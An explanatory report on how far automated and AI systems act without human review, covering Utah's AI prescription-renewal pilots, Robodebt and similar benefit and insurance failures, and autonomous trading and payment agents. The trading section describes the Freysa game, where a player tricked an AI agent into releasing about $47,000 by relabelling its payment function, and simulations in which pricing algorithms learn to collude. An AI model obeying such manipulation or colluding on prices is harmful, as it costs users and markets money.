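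The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a chatbot can renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, the case goes to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

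The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamin E. The AI may renew only drugs on the list, and it may not start a drug or change a dose. According to the state, the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

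Supervision loosens over three phases. A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients and reviews every renewal after the fact for the next 1,000. After that, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. In every phase, a pharmacist still dispenses the drug and can see that an AI approved it, so the patient never depends on the AI alone. However, the pharmacist usually has only the same pharmacy records as the AI.

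Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds were overly cautious.

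These numbers are decent, but they come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about. The state has since begun an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would cut needless escalations but could also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

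According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

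### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. Speaking for himself, the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, gave the clinical reasons in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Patients' conditions often change within six months, he said, and a blood thinner that was safe when prescribed can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

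In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), state officials declined to suspend the pilot. They said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand, that the state could cancel it at any time, and that it was already safe because a doctor was checking every renewal. But a doctor checks every renewal only in the first phase, and the board was worried about what would come after it.

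Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer, considering whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Its best argument is that ordinary prescription renewals are often no better informed. Busy clinics approve them in batches, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Delay can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

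But the memo also concedes much of the doctors' case. It says that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It argues that the drug list already excludes the riskiest renewals, but proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several others. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Those taking chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test, which seems to conflict with the claim that the list omits drugs needing routine monitoring. As a compromise on full records, the office requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share them or book a free telehealth visit, but patients can refuse both.

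Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Those fears may explain some of it, but they don't answer the point about stomach ulcers. Utah did remove flecainide, and Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that it has set up a working group with the board.

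Responsibility is less settled. Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. The memo told the company to delete the first clause and drop the cap for renewals. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline that doctor merely for being named.

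### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah's later agreements are narrower. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. It cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and it must pass the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Its agreement rate with doctors must be above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second. Doctronic's agreement with Utah set no minimum rate, and its 91% is below both of Legion's thresholds, though the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

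Nolla Health began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI writes first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give a medical history and upload photographs of their face. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and patients check in weekly. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, but a poor choice of acne cream will rarely do serious harm.

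*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review that are shorter than Doctronic's. KSL reports a slightly longer second stage of about 500 additional patients.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI may | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Prescribe acne treatments for the skin |
| Doctor approves first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
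| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and Boyd says members of the medical board helped develop the pilot. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If a serious error happened once in 500 prescriptions, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 100.

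*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In an undated presentation, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah asks the medical board to help judge about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk, but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone planned.

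### Where autonomy stops

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025 and more than 1,300 by the end of the year. About three-quarters are for radiology, where they typically measure, highlight or sort images for a specialist. The list does not record which devices act without a clinician. The few clear cases are the three eye-screening systems and, if their software counts as AI, insulin pumps.

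Since 2016, American law has exempted some software from device regulation if a clinician can review the reasons behind its recommendations. Software that replaces the clinician cannot qualify, but Doctronic may avoid device regulation in practice. Its executives told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they regard prescription renewals as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told IT Brief UK that either the states or the agency could have a claim to jurisdiction, and that the agency might choose not to intervene, as it has with medical marijuana.

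Most surgical robots have little autonomy. The most common type, Intuitive's da Vinci, copies the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded 49 robots and put 86% at the lowest level, at which the surgeon is in continuous control. A few can carry out a plan, such as milling bone to a set shape, while the surgeon watches and can stop them. In research, a Johns Hopkins team reported in 2025 that a robot trained on videos of surgery had clipped and cut the vessels and ducts of eight gallbladders without human help. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

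In intensive care, some ventilators adjust a patient's breathing support by themselves, but they follow written rules and staff are nearby. Machine-learning systems there mostly give advice. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained an "AI Clinician" on hospital records to choose doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients in the records died least often when their doctors' doses happened to match those the AI recommended. This is weak support for letting the AI control the doses itself, because the patients who got different doses may have been sicker to begin with.

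Neither of Utah's renewal pilots allows the AI to renew controlled drugs such as opioids. People have strong reasons to lie to a chatbot to get these drugs, and the outside testers' findings suggest that some might succeed. The state's safeguard is a block on dispensing them, which is meant to hold even if a patient persuades the AI to approve one.

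## Which decisions about benefits, credit and insurance are automated?

Software approves many loans, travel permits and benefit renewals without anyone looking at the individual case. Refusals and penalties more often involve a person, though in some systems that person could not see why the software had picked the case. The best-known failure, Australia's Robodebt scheme, used no machine learning, only a calculation simple enough to do on paper. It billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts that had no legal basis.

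### How software decides about a person

Most of these systems work in four steps:

1. The software collects records about a person. It either compares two sets of records (a data match) or combines many facts into a score, such as the chance that a borrower will not repay.
2. It checks the result against a threshold.
3. If the result crosses the threshold, something happens to the person, such as a refused loan, a stopped payment or a bill.
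4. The person can appeal.

If a payment stops before anyone has reviewed the case, the system has acted without human supervision, even if a tribunal restores the money a year later.

A system with a low threshold for flagging fraud catches more cheats but also flags more honest people. Fortune (2024) describes a Danish algorithm used to find people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Campaigners found that 90% of the cases it opened were not fraud. Random checks might do worse, so that figure alone doesn't show that the algorithm is bad. It also matters what happens to wrongly flagged people during the check. In Australia and the Netherlands, they could lose money before anyone had established that they had done anything wrong.

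### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people who had received too much in benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights under review. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency at the time. If the average was higher and the person supplied no further information, the government claimed a debt.

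Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system treats her as having had A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

The Robodebt royal commission described the automation as business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Such rules are easy to inspect, but that did not help here. The court said it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not earn a steady wage. The commissioner blamed public servants' eagerness to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack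 of a legal basis (reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

By late 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected A$751 million of it. The commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

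The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and agreed to pay A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement, which splits A$475 million among about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide. It puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

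### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, unlike Robodebt's designers, kept officials in the process. In 2013 it began scoring childcare benefit claims with a model that partly learned from data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The authority suspended payments to parents the model selected. Officials investigated these parents but could not see what information had produced their scores. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

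The model caused less of the scandal than its fame suggests. Between 2004 and 2019, parents had to repay all the benefits they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). This practice began nine years before the model was introduced. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The model affected who came under suspicion, but suspicion ruined parents because the repayment rules were harsh and the tax authority was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud checks.

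The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims and had awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The total budget for the recovery operation is €11.3 billion. The Netherlands' human rights institute has ruled on 31 individual complaints and found unlawful discrimination in 28. In a letter to parliament, the government kept its aim of compensating every affected parent by the end of 2027.

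NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper investigation based on internal documents and seven people close to the process. If the investigation is right, nearly half of the parents recognised as victims were wrongly compensated.

### American health insurers

Three large American insurers face lawsuits alleging that software helped them refuse to pay for care. Staff at each insurer took part in the decisions, so the dispute is about whether they actually reviewed the claims.

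The complaint against Cigna concerns PxDx, a program that checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports the allegation that Cigna's doctors used it to reject claims in batches at about one per second. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint, because a doctor cannot read a medical file in a second.

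The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth used it for patients recovering in nursing facilities under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's insurance for older people. Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, was covered for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

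According to the lawsuit over nH Predict, about 90% of challenged denials were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and 18 overturned. These figures do not establish the 90% error rate often reported for nH Predict. The rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 90%, if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as challenged ones. It is probably somewhere in between, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it cannot be calculated from the appeals alone.

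UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and told the court that thousands of doctors and care coordinators took part in them. However, Potter cites internal documents setting a 2023 target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target could be disciplined. An employee working to that target reviews the tool's projections only nominally. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool. The timing suggests that the tool contributed to the increase, though the company could have changed other policies too.

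No court has decided who is right. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records on the tool's purpose, staff incentives and its internal AI review board, but not the source code. In August, the patients' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth should not be allowed to add another defence because the deadline had passed a year earlier. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The Cigna suit and a similar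 one against Humana over nH Predict were still under way in September.

### Which decisions are final without a human?

Credit is probably the most automated of these fields. The American lending company Upstart reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went from application to payment with no human involvement on its side. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but they do not have to offer a review of the refusal by a person.

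Governments are more cautious with visas, at least on paper. Canada's immigration department uses software to find routine visitor visa applicants eligible, but an officer still checks for security problems and makes the final decision, and only an officer can refuse. The law behind ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel permit for visitors who need no visa, allows more automation. The system issues the permit by itself if an applicant matches nothing in the databases, and sends the case to an official if there is a match. Under both systems, a person reviews an honest traveller's application before it can be refused, but a wrong approval can still let in somebody dangerous.

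Some welfare decisions are automated, but many fraud systems only choose whom officials should investigate. Amnesty International (2026) wants governments to stop using these systems, arguing that data about people is never neutral and that such profiling turns marginalised groups into suspects. The Dutch model is good evidence for the second point. But officials can also be prejudiced when they choose without software, so removing it would not necessarily make the choice fairer.

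In the United States, states can automatically use wage records to renew a person's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without asking for a form. This protects people who would have missed the letter. But in 2023 the federal government found that about 30 states had set up their systems to check whole households together, so children who still qualified lost their insurance because a parent had not returned a form. Nearly half a million people got their cover back.

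### Why the errors stay hidden

The Medicaid mistake was a correlated failure, since one wrong setting affected every household in the same situation. Each family sees only its own letter, so it has little reason to suspect a wider error.

Appeals should reveal patterns in refusals, but few people appeal. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients challenged about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the challenges, according to Potter. Some 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. Software did not make all of the refusals, but automation makes refusing cheaper for insurers, while appealing still takes patients' time.

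Public criticism can take years to stop a scheme. Robodebt ran for three years after it became notorious, and neither the ombudsman nor the appeals tribunal hindered it. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes a separate Australian error that was older and lasted longer, an unlawful way of calculating benefit debts that affected almost three million people and A$4.31 billion. The median debt was A$330, too little for most people to hire a lawyer, and people had owed the money for 19 years on average. The formula itself was wrong, so clerks applying it by hand would have made the same error.

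### The case for automation

Speed is the easiest advantage of automation to demonstrate. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019) that American online lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, and their loans did not default more often.

Software also treats identical cases identically, which people often don't. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to different underwriters, the staff who set premiums. Two underwriters' premiums for the same case typically differed by 55%. Consistency helps only if the rule is right, and Robodebt consistently applied a wrong one.

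The Dutch compensation programme gives a sense of how much work careful human review takes. It employed nearly 1,900 full-time staff and took until the end of 2025 to finish almost all of its assessments. A quick first check had missed about 14,740 of the parents whom the full review later recognised as victims, a third of the total. When the agency formally ruled on parents' objections, it upheld 37% of them at least in part. Few welfare offices could give every claim this much attention, and even then people would make mistakes.

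### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

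Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say it did not know how the score worked, and the agency could say it had decided nothing. By this reasoning, a system may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on its output. In February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data.

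By contrast, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automating significant decisions with permission to do so, provided people are told and can contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Protection under the Act depends more on people objecting, and most of the patients and benefit claimants described above never objected. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring.

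California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has prohibited insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may do that, after considering the patient's own history. Software can still approve care alone, so the law requires human review only where a mistake would leave a patient untreated. It does little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. It also sets no minimum time for reviewing a file.

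## Which trades and payments do machines make on their own?

Software sends most of the orders in large share and futures markets without a person approving each one. Much of this software carries out decisions that people have already made, and banks and funds rarely let newer AI agents choose what to buy or sell. Agents have also begun to make payments, usually within limits that a cardholder sets. Partly because a trading error can ruin a firm within hours, markets have more independent limits on automated systems than roads or hospitals do.

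### How an automated trade happens

An automated trade usually goes through four steps:

1. **Signal.** Software reads prices, news or other data and estimates, for example, that a share is about to rise.
2. **Order.** It picks a quantity and a price.
3. **Risk check.** Separate software at the firm or its broker compares the order with limits that people set beforehand, and rejects it if it is too large or too far from the market price.
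4. **Execution.** The exchange's computer matches the order with an opposite one.

The fastest firms' software reacts in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen. Software that takes ten microseconds could react 25,000 times in that period, so requiring approval for each order would end this kind of trading. People are out of the loop for individual orders. They stay on the loop for the strategy as a whole by setting limits, watching the totals and holding a stop switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones.

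When a fund manager decides to sell a million shares, an *execution algorithm* splits the sale into small pieces to avoid pushing the price down. The software chooses only the timing and size of each piece. At high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, the software also chooses the trades.

No regulator publishes a regular count of algorithmic trading. Common estimates put it at 60 to 75% of American share trading, but they combine software that only carries out orders with software that picks its own trades. Figures are firmer for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, found automated systems on at least one side of almost 80% of trading in currency futures and 62% in share-index futures. Their data ended in 2014, and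 both figures are probably higher now.

It is even less clear how much of this trading relies on models learned from data, because firms keep their methods secret. The best evidence on autonomy comes from a survey of British financial firms, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It found that 75% of firms used AI. About 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

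The October 2026 edition put adoption at 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. The 2% figures in the two editions are not comparable, since one is a share of AI uses and the other is a share of firms. Only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

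AI agents in finance mostly work on fraud detection, customer service and back-office tasks, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. This presumably refers to newer general-purpose models, because older algorithms at firms like these have for years placed orders without human approval.

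### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. It recovered almost as fast and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, took almost five months to work out what had happened. By their account, a fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm to protect its shareholdings. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally or arranged it as a single block. The trader instead used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or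 time.

The weakness of this rule is that high trading volume does not always mean many buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. The regulators found a similar pattern at about 2:45 pm, when high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

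At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and its price began to recover. Trading in individual shares got worse, however, because many firms' systems had paused in response to the strange price moves, leaving few genuine offers to buy or sell. Some orders matched with placeholder prices that dealers had never expected to use, so a few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

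Critics thought the regulators put too much weight on one sale. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way, and that more than half of it came after prices had started to recover. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the algorithm had mostly waited for buyers and that high-frequency traders had driven the price down. CNNMoney (2010) reports that Waddell & Reed, the firm widely identified as the seller, had described itself as one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading complained that the regulators had recommended nothing.

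In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing huge orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the flash crash is still disputed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) concluded that high-frequency firms did not start the fall. They kept trading in their usual way as prices dropped, and this was not enough to absorb the selling.

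The critics are probably right that one fund's sale cannot explain the whole crash. The collapse in individual shares worries regulators more today because it could happen without a faulty program. Each firm had a sensible reason to pause its software, but when many paused at once, the market lost its buyers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until 1 August 2012. In the days before that, its engineers installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC, those servers still contained an old function that Knight no longer meant to use.

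An engineer copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, and on the eighth server it still did. The function was supposed to send out pieces of a customer's order until the order was complete. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function did not stop when the order was complete.

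When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff were on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, its systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody treated these as alarms. Once trading began, the engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven healthy servers. This switched on the old function there too and made the losses grow faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

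The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. It later paid a $12 million penalty. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* identifies the case as the SEC's first enforcement of its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that catch mistaken orders, duplicates and orders above preset credit and capital limits.

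### Limits outside the algorithm

In the United States, share markets now have these main independent limits:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk check | The broker's software rejects mistaken, duplicate or oversized orders | Many small orders, if nothing adds them up |
| Price band | Exchanges block trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% for the largest companies | A steady fall over hours |
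| Market-wide halt | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%; at 20% it stops until the next day | Trouble in a single share |
| Cancellation | Exchanges undo trades at clearly mistaken prices | Unwanted trades at believable prices |
| Clearing | A central body stands between buyer and seller and holds deposits in case one cannot pay | The first firm's own losses |

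Knight's case explains the last two rows. Most of its trades were at believable prices, so they stood. Knight bore the loss, and the people who had sold it the shares still got paid.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but filled in the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up window listing 711 warnings. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The software limit stopped more of the order than the trader did, but a better limit would have blocked all of it.

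The evidence on trading halts is mixed. American markets triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020 and reopened in a reasonably orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, however, price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and the pauses made some of the funds hard to value. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and scrapped it within the first week because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

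Cryptocurrency markets have no market-wide halt. Exchanges lend customers money to trade with, and their software automatically sells a customer's holdings if prices fall too far. Those sales push prices down further, which triggers more sales. On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, exchanges' software closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money in about a day. That total is far larger than the trades Knight's servers made, though it measures the size of the bets, not the money lost.

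### AI agents that pay

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that shopping agents had so far mainly made recommendations, while people carried out the payments. Payment companies are working to automate the payments too. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by October and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

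Card networks do not want agents to handle real card numbers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Mastercard's plan for agents to use a token, a substitute number linked to the customer's chosen card. The network can restrict a token to one agent or one kind of purchase and cancel it without replacing the card.

A spending mandate records what the customer has agreed to. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in 2025, the customer can approve an exact basket of goods with a digital signature before the agent pays. They can also sign instructions in advance, such as "buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for up to $200". The agent can then pay without further approval while the customer is asleep or at work.

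A mandate is an independent limit only if someone other than the agent enforces it. If the bank refuses any charge above $200, the cap holds even when a fraudulent website has fooled the agent. But the cap doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong tickets for $180. A customer who paid by card can dispute the charge and often get the money back, although Breeden considers it unsettled who should pay when an agent makes a mistake.

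Cryptocurrency removes that last protection. Once the network confirms a transfer, no bank can reverse it, and the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a cryptocurrency wallet, told it never to release the money and charged the public to try to make it do so. After 481 failed attempts, someone got it to send them the entire prize, about $47,000, by telling it that its function for approving outgoing payments was for accepting incoming ones.

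Everyone who paid to play Freysa knew the risk, but the weakness the game exposed matters more as agent payments spread to ordinary customers. In September 2026 Mastercard began offering such payments with the blockchain company Alchemy, as PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026). The simplest defence is to keep little money in the agent's wallet, since an agent with $50 can lose only $50 even if someone tricks it.

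### Would AI agents make markets less stable?

The Bank of England's main worry about trading agents is that they will all react the same way to the same trigger. Breeden warned that this could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns about agents at different institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

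Simpler software has already caused trouble of this kind. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily in the same week, apparently because one large fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. Those funds had built their own models, but in the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems well. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. 凤凰网 points out that a bad update from one supplier could make several firms misjudge their risks at once.

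There is also some evidence against the herding argument. In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) tested language models in an experiment that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value and could see others' trades. The models relied more on their own clue and followed the crowd less than the professionals did. But the researchers could steer them into herding by telling them to maximise profit in a situation where following others was profitable, and a real trading firm would probably give them that instruction.

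Pricing programs could also learn to keep prices artificially high without anyone telling them to. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing sellers whose software had access only to market prices and its own profits. The programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, each had learned to punish the other for undercutting it, harshly enough to make price cuts unprofitable. Those 50,000 rounds would take 137 years if prices changed once a day, but about 14 hours if they changed once a second.

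Frick studied the pricing of goods, but a Wharton School simulation found something similar in securities trading, where programs that never communicated came to manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to each other. Both results come from simulated markets, which are much simpler than real ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether algorithmic collusion exists, and that most studies of it used one simple learning method. Collusion would cost investors money gradually, so it is less likely than herding to cause a crash.

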